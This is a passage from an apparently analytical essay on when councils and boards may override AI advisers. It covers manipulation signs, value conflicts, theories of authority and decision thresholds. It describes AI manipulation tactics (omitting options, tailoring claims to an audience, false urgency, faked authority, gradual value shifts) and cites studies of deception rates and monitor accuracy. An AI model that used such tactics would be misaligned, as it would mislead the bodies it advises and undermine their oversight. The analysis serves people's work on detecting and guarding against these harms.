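The definitions differ most clearly on how to classify the missing option. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine can exert coercive power over people who rely on it by hiding results, since it determines what they can choose from. For Susser and colleagues, coercion is overt, so a concealed omission would have to be manipulation. Manipulation is the better description here, because the council could still legally ban lorries and only its knowledge of that option has changed. But a clause should avoid depending on this distinction by naming omitted options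 directly.

The dispute over the frightening forecast is about how much emotion the facts justify. A supplier could say that some framing is unavoidable, because the adviser has to give one figure first. Noggle replies to a similar defence of nudges that a passenger on a crowded train will inevitably bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The adviser could easily have given both the yearly and the ten-year figures. If it gave only the more alarming one, the council can reasonably ask why.

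### Whether an AI must intend to manipulate

Strictly requiring intent could make manipulation useless as a ground for rejecting an AI's advice. Many people doubt that software intends anything, and a council that had to prove it does would probably fail. Yet software can have the same effects as a human manipulator. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It could end up with a version that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

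Some philosophers hold that even humans can manipulate without deliberately intending to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators disregard whether their method of influence shows the other person any reason to act. An AI adviser trained only to get its recommendations adopted would arguably fit Klenk's account, because its training doesn't favour giving good reasons over other ways of winning agreement.

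Lawyers can also attribute an intention to the people around the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible sources, including the designer's or user's intention, the product's purpose and the system's foreseeable effects. On a council, the manipulator might be a colleague. If the mayor's office wrote the adviser's instructions and told it to favour a new bridge, someone there is the manipulator, and the instructions are evidence of their intention.

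*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) includes intent in its definition of manipulation to separate a systematic pattern from behaviour that happens by chance. Without it, a single odd output might count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe technical definitions of intent that could help. In Henry Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An investigator would probably need access to the system's internal model of the world to apply these conditions, and a council will rarely have that access.

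An override clause doesn't need to require intent to mislead, because overriding advice doesn't punish anyone. Intent should matter to a court fining a supplier, but a council has the same reason to discard a misleading recommendation whether it resulted from planning, training or chance. Evidence of a pattern matters more when the council considers further steps, such as reopening earlier decisions.

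### Signs that a council can observe

A council can look for four signs of manipulation instead of trying to prove intent. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, and people may not notice them without help.

To check whether an adviser has left out options, officials can list the feasible ones before they see its list, then compare the two. If its options for protecting a damaged bridge don't include a lorry ban, they can ask why. There may be a good reason, for example that heavy traffic isn't causing the damage. Omissions are more worrying if they repeatedly favour the same kind of recommendation.

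Officials can test whether an adviser's answers change with its audience by asking the same question twice with the same facts, describing the council as keen on a new bridge the first time and opposed to it the second. The adviser may reasonably change its level of detail, or its ranking of options if the council's stated priorities differ, but the estimated cost and risk of failure should stay the same. This check comes closest to measuring intent as Carroll and colleagues define it, because it shows whether the system adapts its claims to the people it is trying to influence.

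**Pressure to decide quickly** can be manipulative, though some deadlines are real. A cracked beam, for example, may justify an emergency meeting. A council can ask what would happen if it waited a month and whether anyone besides the adviser can confirm the deadline. If the adviser's word is the only evidence that the matter is urgent, the council should give that claim little weight.

The adviser might cite something nobody can check, such as an unnamed expert consensus or a study that officials can't find. A capable system may be right about things its users can't verify, so such a claim isn't necessarily false. It becomes suspicious when the recommendation depends on it and the adviser can't justify the recommendation another way.

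Evidence on how often AI systems produce such signs comes mainly from simulations. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI models each held 1,000 short conversations with a simulated user, and an AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics. The models never flatly denied facts or insisted on a false claim. Obfuscation averaged between 2 and 3 points, while false urgency and faked authority averaged below 1. The two rarer tactics were associated with a larger loss of the user's resistance, and faked authority had the steepest effect of all 15. If human users react similarly, a council should take even one instance of faked authority seriously, and it will miss much of the problem if it looks only for outright lies.

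These scores are a poor guide to how often a real adviser would manipulate people. The models received hidden instructions that set their main objective, and versions of GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which a council would not normally see. Human annotators scored a sample of the conversations, but the users in them were simulated.

### A working test

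The following test draws on the accounts of faulty reasoning but leaves out intent and harm:

A recommendation is manipulative if how the adviser presented it, or what the adviser left out, favoured one decision and probably gave the body a less accurate view of its choice than a plain version would have.

A plain version contains the same evidence and argument, every feasible option that the adviser or the body's staff can identify, and risks expressed in more than one way. It gives a source for each deadline and contains no praise. It marks important claims as unverified if staff can't check them. The adviser can still argue for a particular decision in it, so honest persuasion passes the test.

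The frightening forecast is manipulative if the school bus and the single figure left councillors with an exaggerated idea of the danger. Omitting the lorry ban is manipulative because it was a serious alternative to the recommendation, and a plain version would have included it. The praise is usually not manipulative, unless it led the chair to trust the advice more than the evidence justified. The warning about cost is clearly not manipulative, because a plain version would be just as unwelcome. An honest error is not manipulative either, since it would appear in the plain version too, and the council can reject it as an error.

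Influence doesn't have to be hidden to fail this test. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires, and a council should be able to object to pressure that everyone in the room has noticed. Councillors also don't have to show that they lost the ability to decide for themselves, which few politicians would admit in writing. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous.

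The weakest part of the test is the comparison with a plain version, because whoever writes that version has to decide what is neutral. Vivid language can correct a false impression as well as create one. If councillors had ignored dry warnings about the bridge for years, mentioning the school bus might have given them a more accurate view of the danger, in which case the advice would pass. Members who oppose a new bridge will probably disagree, and the test provides no way to settle that disagreement.

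It also misses some manipulation. A single deliberate lie looks the same as an error unless the adviser gives a different answer to another audience. Staff can't add an option that none of them has thought of, and such omissions will become more common as advisers become more capable than the people checking them.

Slow changes in what councillors value are even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts, but conversations with an AI assistant gradually push her to put economic needs first. If an adviser did this to a council over several years, each recommendation might match its plain version, and the councillors comparing the two would already have changed their priorities.

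## What it means for advice to conflict with a body's values

Advice can be honest and accurate but serve the wrong purpose. An AI might correctly calculate which hospital site would save the most lives, but a health board with a special duty to remote villages could still have good reason to choose another. This is a value conflict between the board and its adviser. Members could easily stretch the term to cover any recommendation they dislike, so a clause that allows override for value conflicts has to distinguish them from disagreements about facts.

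### Facts, weights and aims

Suppose the board must choose between two sites, and its AI adviser recommends the one near the city. Members might dispute a factual estimate, such as how long an ambulance takes to reach the site in winter. They might accept every estimate but think the adviser gave too little weight to remote areas. Or they might object to the adviser's aims, for instance because it counted savings on staff costs, which the board considers irrelevant to the choice.

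Only disagreements about aims, or how much weight to give them, are value conflicts. A rough test is whether more evidence could settle the disagreement. The board could check the adviser's estimate by timing ambulances for a winter, but no measurement could settle how many lives saved in the city should count for one saved in a village.

The distinction affects how much of the advice the board has to give up. If it disputes only the weights, it can keep the adviser's forecasts and rank the sites again itself. If it doubts the forecasts, or suspects manipulation, it can't rely on any ranking based on those forecasts.

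An apparently factual figure can also contain value judgements. "Lives saved" might mean deaths prevented next year or over thirty years. An adviser that counted years of life instead would favour the site nearer to young families. Members who see only the total may argue about its accuracy when they really disagree about what it should measure.

### Two hospital sites

The adviser forecasts that the city site would save 100 lives a year, 90 in the city and 10 in remote areas. A site in the valley would save 80, 40 in the city and 40 in remote areas. The adviser ranks sites by total lives saved, so it recommends the city. The board's mandate gives extra weight to remote areas but doesn't specify how much.

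If a life saved in the city counts as 1 and a life saved in a remote area counts as *w*, the city site scores 90 + 10*w* and the valley site scores 40 + 40*w*. The scores are equal when 30*w* = 50, so the valley site ranks higher when *w* is above 5/3, or about 1.67.

| Weight of a remote life | City site | Valley site | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | City |
| 1.5 | 105 | 100 | City |
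| 1.67 | 106.7 | 106.7 | Equal |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | Valley |

The board can also consider the choice without algebra. Choosing the valley would save 30 more people a year in remote areas and 50 fewer in the city. If members think their mandate calls for that trade, they have a value conflict that justifies an override. If they would count each remote life as 1.5 city lives, their values still differ from the adviser's, but the city site is better under both weightings, so they have no reason to reject the recommendation.

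The threshold depends on the forecasts. If the valley site would save only 35 remote lives, the ranking flips at a weight of 2. A board that used a weight of 1.8 would choose the valley on the original forecast and the city on the revised one. Members should check how reliable the forecasts are before they argue about values.

A conflict over aims can make the calculation irrelevant. If the law required a hospital within an hour of every resident, and only the valley site met this requirement, the board would have to choose that site whatever weight the calculation used.

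### Whether superior knowledge gives a right to decide

An adviser that knows more than the board about almost everything might also know better how to weigh lives. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about human experts under the name *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument for it in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). Adapted to the hospital, it goes as follows:

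1. Some answers to the question of where to build are better than others.
2. The adviser knows the best answer and the board does not.
3. Whoever knows the best answer should decide.
4. Therefore the adviser should decide.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Deferring to a doctor's medical knowledge makes sense, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

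The argument needs a principle that connects expertise with authority. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund holds that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. That range includes people who are mistaken, but not those who are crazy or vicious. He rejects the more obvious principle that whoever actually knows best may rule, because it would give Catholics a right to rule if Catholicism were true.

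Few claims to political expertise would pass that test. Estlund's example is a proposal to give economists or educated voters more say. A reasonable citizen could worry that such people share an unidentified trait that distorts their judgement. Similarly, developers can test an AI adviser for the biases they know about, but a villager could reasonably suspect that it has others.

Knowledge still matters to authority. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong. The verdict has that force partly because trials tend to reach correct results. A coin toss would be equally fair to everyone, but nobody would think its result deserved the same respect. By this reasoning, a board that never read its adviser's forecasts would weaken its claim to decide.

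Critics have raised several objections to Estlund's test. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes doubts about whether there is a principled way to separate reasonable views from unreasonable ones. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. That is a serious problem for a hospital board, since some reasonable residents will surely doubt its competence too. Caplan similarly argued that a ruling majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, and that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

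The hospital board's authority comes from the law that created it and gave it this decision. The adviser has no such authorisation, so the board can reject step 3 without relying on Estlund's test. This argument would fail if the legislature gave the decision to the adviser, and the dispute about what makes authority legitimate would then matter a great deal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that authorisation could become unconditional in practice, because nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that people regarded as superintelligent.

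The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, as Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. If incompetence can disqualify people from power, a board that repeatedly misread its forecasts might lose its claim to decide. But that wouldn't mean the adviser should take over, because the government could appoint a better board.

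### When following an authority is justified

Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority provides a better case for deference. According to Raz, a person has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's directions than by relying on her own judgement. Experts therefore don't have authority simply because they know more. Raz developed the theory in the 1980s and later revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority*.

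Viehoff's reconstruction of the argument can be applied to the board. The adviser is an expert for the board on a given matter if its judgements on that matter are more reliable than the board's. The board has reason to fulfil its duties as well as it can within reasonable limits of time and money, and following a more reliable judge is one way to do so. The board therefore has reason to follow the adviser and set aside its own competing judgement.

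*Authority* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) explains Raz's view that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons for acting, so she shouldn't simply weigh it alongside them. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two sites 90 per cent of the time and a board does so 70 per cent of the time. If the board overrides the adviser whenever they disagree, it will always get its own choice and still be right only 70 per cent of the time. It can benefit from the adviser's choices only by sometimes following advice it thinks is wrong.

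Raz's theory nevertheless supports letting a body override advice that conflicts with its values. He holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An adviser that counts all lives equally fails to do this for a board whose mandate favours remote areas, so following its advice could lead the board away from its duties, no matter how good the forecasts are. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and what a region owes its most isolated residents may be one of them.

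The main objections concern what people can know about an authority. Viehoff argues that expertise can justify authority only if people can identify the expert reliably enough. If working out which expert to follow is as hard as the original question, deference doesn't help. People may also have reason to follow different experts. One board member might trust the health ministry's AI system and another a university's, so neither would have authority over the whole board. Placani (2021) also doubts that people can know whether an authority meets Raz's conditions.

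Rost (2026) applies this concern to AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. On Raz's account, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record. Rost argues that this becomes difficult when the authority is far more capable than the people it directs.

With values, the problem arises even if the adviser is no more capable than the board. Members can compare its forecasts with the deaths hospitals later recorded, but no later event could show that a remote life should have counted for 1.2 instead of 2, so the adviser can't build a track record on weights. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) favours Jäger's definition, which ties authority over beliefs to a specific domain. On that definition, the adviser could be an authority on ambulance times without being one on the region's obligations to its villages.

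Raz's argument becomes strong again once the board has chosen its weights. If members settle on a weight of 2 and ask the adviser to compare forty sites, ranking them is a matter of forecasting and arithmetic, which the adviser probably does better than they do. A member who dislikes the ranking would need to find a factual error or ask the board to reconsider the weight.

### Whose values count

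A board's legal mandate, its members' own views and the public's views can conflict. Suppose the mandate favours remote areas, but most members would privately count all lives equally, and a survey finds that most residents agree with them. Members could then use either their own views or public opinion to justify choosing a city site.

The mandate should come first because the board's authority comes from it. Members who ignored it because they believed they knew better would themselves be mistaking expertise for authority. They can legitimately apply their own views where the mandate leaves room, as it does here by not specifying a number. They could defend a weight of 1.3 or 2.5, but not a weight of 1. A cabinet has more freedom to set its aims, though it must answer for them to parliament and voters.

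Public opinion can help the board use its discretion, or support a request to change the mandate. It shouldn't replace the mandate, especially if the board is relying on an AI system's summary of that opinion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* recommends treating AI-assisted summaries of public judgement as tools that help a community understand itself, and argues that making them binding would be profoundly disempowering.

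Averages of public opinion can also mislead. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, warns that fitting one set of preferences to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. If half the region's residents gave remote lives a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the average would be 2. The board would then choose the valley site using a weight that nobody supports.

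An override clause should specify which of these sources the body may rely on, and in what order. Otherwise, members could pick whichever source supports the decision they already prefer.

### When the advice exposes an inconsistency

Value conflict is hardest to judge when the board's own values are inconsistent. Suppose the board could fund only one of two projects last year. A stroke unit would save 15 lives a year, all in the city, and an ambulance base would save 12, all in remote areas. The board chose the stroke unit. If it considered only lives saved, that choice implies that it valued a remote life less than 1.25 times as much as a city life (15/12). Choosing the valley hospital requires a weight above 1.67, so no single weight justifies both decisions.

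If the adviser points this out and the board rejects its advice because "our values differ", the board may be protecting a mistake. It might have been wrong last year or might be wrong now. The calculation may also leave something out, such as the stroke unit's role in training nurses for the whole region. The adviser can show that the two decisions are inconsistent, but this doesn't establish which one the board should revise.

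The board should still be free to override the advice here, but it should have to say which explanation it accepts. If it now thinks the stroke unit was a mistake, it can choose the valley without contradicting itself and reconsider the ambulance base. If it can't explain the difference, its claim of a value conflict is weak.

A group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose a board's three members rank three sites. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The board then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Nowak cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining preferences satisfies every desirable condition. A body's inconsistency therefore doesn't prove bad faith or poor reasoning.

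Which past decisions the adviser cites also matters. A board that has made hundreds of decisions will have made some that conflict with almost any new one. Before the board accepts that it has been inconsistent, it should also ask for past decisions that support its current view.

### Value conflict as an excuse

A board could reject any inconvenient finding by claiming a value conflict. Suppose a member has promised voters a hospital in the valley, but the adviser's figures favor a site in the city. After seeing the figures, she can claim that remote lives should count double. As long as the valley site saves more remote lives than the city site, a large enough weight on those lives will put it ahead, and nobody can prove that her weight is wrong.

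The best way to make a false claim of value conflict easier to recognise is to have the board state its weights before it sees the recommendation. If it chose 1.5 in March and the adviser recommends the city in May, members can't claim a value conflict without explaining what changed their minds. If it chose 2, anyone can check that its stated values favour the valley. The board can still override the recommendation in either case.

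Nowak's aid-allocation model is designed to divide the work between people and software when there isn't enough money to help every household. A person sets the weights on seven ethical criteria and can veto any decision. The software ranks households and prepares a queue for human review, but can't reject anyone. By default, two criteria have no effect on the ranking of real households. Nowak describes this as an ethics decision for the aid programme, not an engineering one.

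The model also shows that setting weights isn't enough, because the formula itself can contain a value judgement. None of the model's criteria takes account of household size. Meeting the same share of a household's needs therefore scores the same for eight adults as for two, although the model's cost formula makes basic needs about 3.2 times as expensive for eight. Large households thus look like poor value for money, even though nobody chose a weight against them. Before approving the weights, a body could ask the adviser to rank some invented cases to check for such effects.

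Nowak tested the model on 5.6 million simulated sessions, using preferences he had written in advance, and the model passed all 16 planned checks. The tests suggest the software can recover people's weights from their choices, at least when the people are simulated. They did not measure whether stating weights first makes real decision-makers less likely to invent excuses.

There are two reasons to expect only partial success. Members who can guess the forecasts can choose a weight that produces the result they want. In a small region, most members would know which site was closer to the villages. Members can also learn about their own values from a recommendation. They may not realise how much they care about isolation until they see the highest-ranked plan leave one valley two hours from a hospital.

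The board should therefore be able to change its weights after seeing the advice, provided it gives a reason and applies the new weights to later decisions. The second condition discourages insincere changes, because members who double the weight of remote lives to get their preferred hospital will have to use the same weight when they next choose between a city clinic and a rural ambulance base.

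### Agreement with the adviser's reasons

A board that hasn't stated how it weighs its values might judge the adviser by its reasons instead, and assume that if it argues from the board's values, it also shares the board's priorities. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people choose between AI advisers that match their values in different ways. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three advisers.

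One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Some participants valued caring for others above achievement, which favoured the party. One adviser recommended it to them as a way to show care, and another because it would strengthen their reputation. The third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

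When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons in 40 per cent of cases, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision in 31 per cent, and the one that shared only their decision in 29 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, though the study didn't test that explanation.

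The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The adviser that matched both gained 12.9 percentage points on the one that matched only their reasons, although no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants also chose no adviser more often as its role grew, from 12 per cent of cases when they could consult one to 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. Those who held one value much more strongly than its rival were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or have it draft a message.

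These results concern which adviser people would choose, not whether they follow its advice or reject it at the right times. The choices were hypothetical, and participants made them alone. Park and colleagues also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. In the new tasks, participants could not see the advisers' replies before choosing, so the larger role alone may not explain the change in preference.

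If boards respond similarly, members may be willing to hear a contrary recommendation when the adviser explains it in terms they care about. That would help an honest adviser, but it could also hide a conflict of values. The hospital adviser might argue that the city site would free ambulances for remote areas, even though its ranking still counted every life equally. Members would recognise their own concern in the argument and might not ask how the adviser had weighted lives.

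## How strong the grounds for rejection must be

A body that suspects its adviser of manipulation will rarely be certain. It may have noticed a missing option, or a deadline that nobody else can confirm, and it must decide whether that is enough to reject the advice. One view is that a body owes no reason for declining mere advice. Another is that it should reject advice on modest suspicion, because manipulation can do great harm. A third is that it should reject advice only on strong evidence, because the adviser is usually right.

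### Three views of the evidence a body needs

The EU's Court of First Instance has held that an institution that disregards a scientific opinion must say why, with reasons of at least the same scientific level, even if the committee that gave the opinion is purely advisory (Segnana 2002, in *The Precautionary Principle*). The case began in 1998, when the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found that the evidence behind an earlier Danish ban did not justify that ban. Pfizer, the only producer, sued the Council and lost. The committee later made a remark without giving reasons, and the court did not count it as a scientific opinion.

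Officials who go against human advisers may also have to answer for it in public. The Food and Drug Administration approved a drug after ten of the eleven members of its advisory committee found the evidence of efficacy inadequate. A third of the committee resigned, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*. Rochelle Walensky, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended a Covid booster for people whose jobs put them at high risk after her advisers declined to. Citeline's *Walensky Defends Decision To Go Against Advisors On Pfizer COVID Booster Recommendation* reports that she publicly defended the decision as "a scientific close call". An AI adviser can't resign in protest, so a body that rejects its advice will probably feel less of this pressure.

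The first view is right that the body needs nobody's permission. It doesn't help the body decide when rejecting the advice would be wise.

The case for acting on modest suspicion resembles the precautionary principle that the Council relied on. In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that authorities may act against a health risk before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent, but not on "mere conjecture". Similarly, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly.

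The same paper gives an example that favours the third view. Doctors want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. Rejecting good advice can also do harm. In the earlier example, the adviser picks the better of two sites 90 per cent of the time and the board 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 34 of 100 decisions, and the adviser will be right in 27 of those. The board would have to be good at picking out the other seven before its overrides did more good than harm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a model of this kind and finds that a general tendency to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

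But that calculation gives every error equal weight and assumes errors are accidental. A manipulative adviser could be right 90 per cent of the time and wrong on the few decisions that matter most to whoever is steering it. The body therefore has to consider how much it would lose in each case, as well as how often the adviser is right.

### The threshold

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a city council sign a thirty-year toll contract with a company that will replace its ageing bridge. The council's engineers have prepared a fallback, which is to ban lorries and repair the bridge. Let *h* be the value of following the advice if it is honest, *b* the value of the fallback and *m* the value of following the advice if it is manipulative, where *h* > *b* > *m*. The units are arbitrary because only the differences between these values affect the result.

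If *p* is the probability that the advice is manipulative, following it is worth (1 − *p*)*h* + *pm* on average. Rejecting it is worth *b*. The council does better by rejecting the advice when

*p* > (*h* − *b*) / (*h* − *m*)

The numerator is the council's loss from a false override, and the denominator is that loss plus *b* − *m*, the loss from a missed override. If the loss from a missed override is ten times the loss from a false one, the council should reject the advice once the odds of manipulation exceed one to ten.

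| Decision | *h* | *b* | *m* | Reject above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year toll contract | 100 | 80 | −120 | 9% |
| One-year maintenance plan | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50% |
| Toll contract, weak fallback | 100 | 50 | −120 | 23% |
| Toll contract, strong fallback | 100 | 95 | −120 | 2% |

The second and third views are therefore each right about some decisions. Modest suspicion is enough to reject a contract that could bind the council for decades, but rejecting a maintenance plan that it can drop next year requires much stronger evidence. The last two rows show that the fallback also matters, because a council with a good alternative can reject advice on weaker grounds.

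The rule comes from medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described it in 1975 as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. In *The threshold model revisited*, each of the four combinations of treatment and disease has its own value. The council's version is simpler because it assumes that the fallback is worth the same whether or not the adviser is honest. That assumption would be wrong if the engineers had built the fallback on the adviser's traffic forecasts.

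Putting numbers on the outcomes is the hard part. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have not agreed on the best way to determine the threshold even for particular diseases. A council has far fewer past cases to learn from and, unlike doctors, may get its numbers from the adviser it suspects. If the adviser convinced councillors that the lorry ban was worth only 40, the threshold for rejecting the toll contract would rise from 9 to 27 per cent. Someone other than the adviser should therefore estimate at least the value of the fallback.

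A member's own threshold may also differ from the one that suits the body. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who keeps her own answer when her confidence in it is above a cut-off and otherwise adopts the AI's. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, her cut-off falls, and she ignores some recommendations that would have made her more accurate. A reward for relying on it has the opposite effect. A councillor who expects blame for rejecting advice has a similar incentive to follow it. If the blame is equivalent to losing 30 points, the fallback is worth 50 to her instead of 80, and she will not reject the advice until manipulation is 23 per cent likely.

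### The base rate

To apply the threshold, the council needs to estimate the probability that a recommendation is manipulative. That probability depends both on the warning sign and on the base rate, which is the share of all recommendations that are manipulative. Suppose 2 per cent of recommendations are manipulative, and a warning sign appears in 60 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of honest ones.

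| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 manipulative | 12 | 8 |
| 980 honest | 98 | 882 |

Of the 110 recommendations with a warning sign, 12 are manipulative, or about 11 per cent. That is just enough to justify rejecting the toll contract and far too little to justify rejecting the maintenance plan. Even where rejection is justified, about nine in ten such rejections discard honest advice. A council that reviewed its record would therefore find that most of its suspicions had been wrong, but it would be a mistake to stop acting on them for decisions like the toll contract.

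The margin is narrow, though. Following all the flagged advice on such contracts would average 76 points, against 80 for the fallback. Following it would be better if the base rate were below about 1.6 per cent instead of 2.

Reducing false alarms would help more than making detection more sensitive. Even if the sign appeared in every manipulative recommendation, only 17 per cent of flagged recommendations would be manipulative. If the sign still appeared in 60 per cent of manipulative recommendations but in only 1 per cent of honest ones, the figure would be 55 per cent. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same point about software that detects computer break-ins, concluding that the false alarm rate limits how well it performs.

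Nobody has measured how often AI systems that advise governments or boards manipulate them. The nearest figures come from AI companies, which measure related behaviour in their own products. Anthropic found potential for severe distortion of users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude, and milder potential in about 1 in 60. About 3 per cent of conversations about law and government had the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The study, by Sharma and colleagues, measured potential because the researchers mostly couldn't observe what users really valued or did afterwards. Most of these users had asked the AI to judge or decide for them, which isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense. Another AI model rated the conversations. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, but wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,300 would be enough to produce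 the figure for severe cases.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that an automated monitor had flagged deception in about 2.1 per cent of responses from the model's reasoning version, compared with 4.8 per cent for the older o3. On an internal test set, 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of deceptive conversations. If both figures held in ordinary use, about 2 per cent of the reasoning version's responses would be deceptive. But the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so it would be lower in ordinary use if the test set contained more deception. The monitor also counted minor cases, and it read the model's private reasoning, which a council would rarely see. It may also be less accurate on later models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model is harder to monitor than its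 predecessor. A base rate of 2 per cent is therefore reasonable as an example, but a council should not rely on it as an estimate.

Computer scientists have studied what to do without such an estimate. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) considers problems such as ski rental, in which a skier must keep choosing between renting and buying skis without knowing how long the season will last. The skier gets advice about the season from someone who may be malicious. *Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (2023) describes how researchers judge a strategy by its results when the advice is free of error and when an adversary has written it to do as much damage as possible. The best strategies can't improve in one case without doing worse in the other.

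The council could use the same approach by signing a shorter contract. One midway between the full contract and the fallback would be worth 90 if the advice was honest and −20 if it was manipulative. Compared with the full contract, the council would give up 10 points if the advice was honest to avoid losing another 100 if it was manipulative. On average, the shorter contract never beats the better of the other two options, but it limits the loss when the council can't tell which of them is better.

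### Pausing to check

A council that has seen a warning sign can often delay its decision and ask someone else to examine the advice. Suppose this independent check catches 80 per cent of manipulative advice and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest advice. Among the 110 recommendations already flagged, it would flag 9.6 of the 12 manipulative ones and 9.8 of the 98 honest ones.

| What the council knows | Probability of manipulation | Toll contract (threshold 9%) | Maintenance plan (threshold 50%) |
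|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign only | 11% | Reject | Follow |
| Warning sign and second alarm | 49% | Reject | Follow, narrowly |
| Warning sign, then all-clear | Under 3% | Follow | Follow |

For contracts like the toll contract, rejecting all flagged advice is worth 80 points on average, while checking it first and rejecting only what fails is worth about 92. With the check, the council would discard about 10 honest recommendations in every 1,000 instead of 98, but it would follow two or three additional manipulative ones. It should therefore pause to check if the check and the delay together lose less than about 12 points.

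The check is pointless for the maintenance plan because the council would follow the advice whatever the result. A medical test is likewise useful only if its result could change the treatment. Checking every suspicious recommendation would waste effort on decisions the council can easily undo.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer's single threshold becomes two when a test is available. A doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, and treats without testing above the upper one. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* also describes this division. The council can work out both thresholds for the toll contract. Compared with following the advice at once, a check gains 200 points each time it stops manipulative advice and loses 20 each time it stops honest advice, for an average gain of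 160*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Compared with rejecting the advice at once, the average gain is 18(1 − *p*) − 40*p*.

If checking and waiting lost the council no points, it should check whenever the probability of manipulation is between about 1 and 31 per cent. If they lost it 5 points, that range would narrow to between 4 and 22 per cent. When the probability is above the range, the council should reject the advice without waiting. The flagged contract, at 11 per cent, is well inside both ranges.

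Delay can do more harm than it first appears to. A damaged bridge gets worse while experts examine the advice, and withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than one with mild symptoms. Checks also take staff time. At a week each, 110 checks would keep one engineer busy for more than two years. If the person behind the manipulation wants nothing to happen, a long pause gives them what they want. An interim measure, such as a temporary lorry ban, makes waiting safer.

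Computer security specialists face a similar choice. Acting on every alarm wastes effort when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to both.

These calculations assume that the check is independent. If the checker used another copy of the same AI model, or the same incomplete list of options, it would tend to repeat the first result. A check that always agreed with the warning sign would leave the probability at 11 per cent, however confident the checker was. *Beyond AI advice* gives a reason to keep the judgements separate. It finds that showing people the AI's advice tends to work less well than having a person and the AI judge separately, then letting a second person settle any disagreement.

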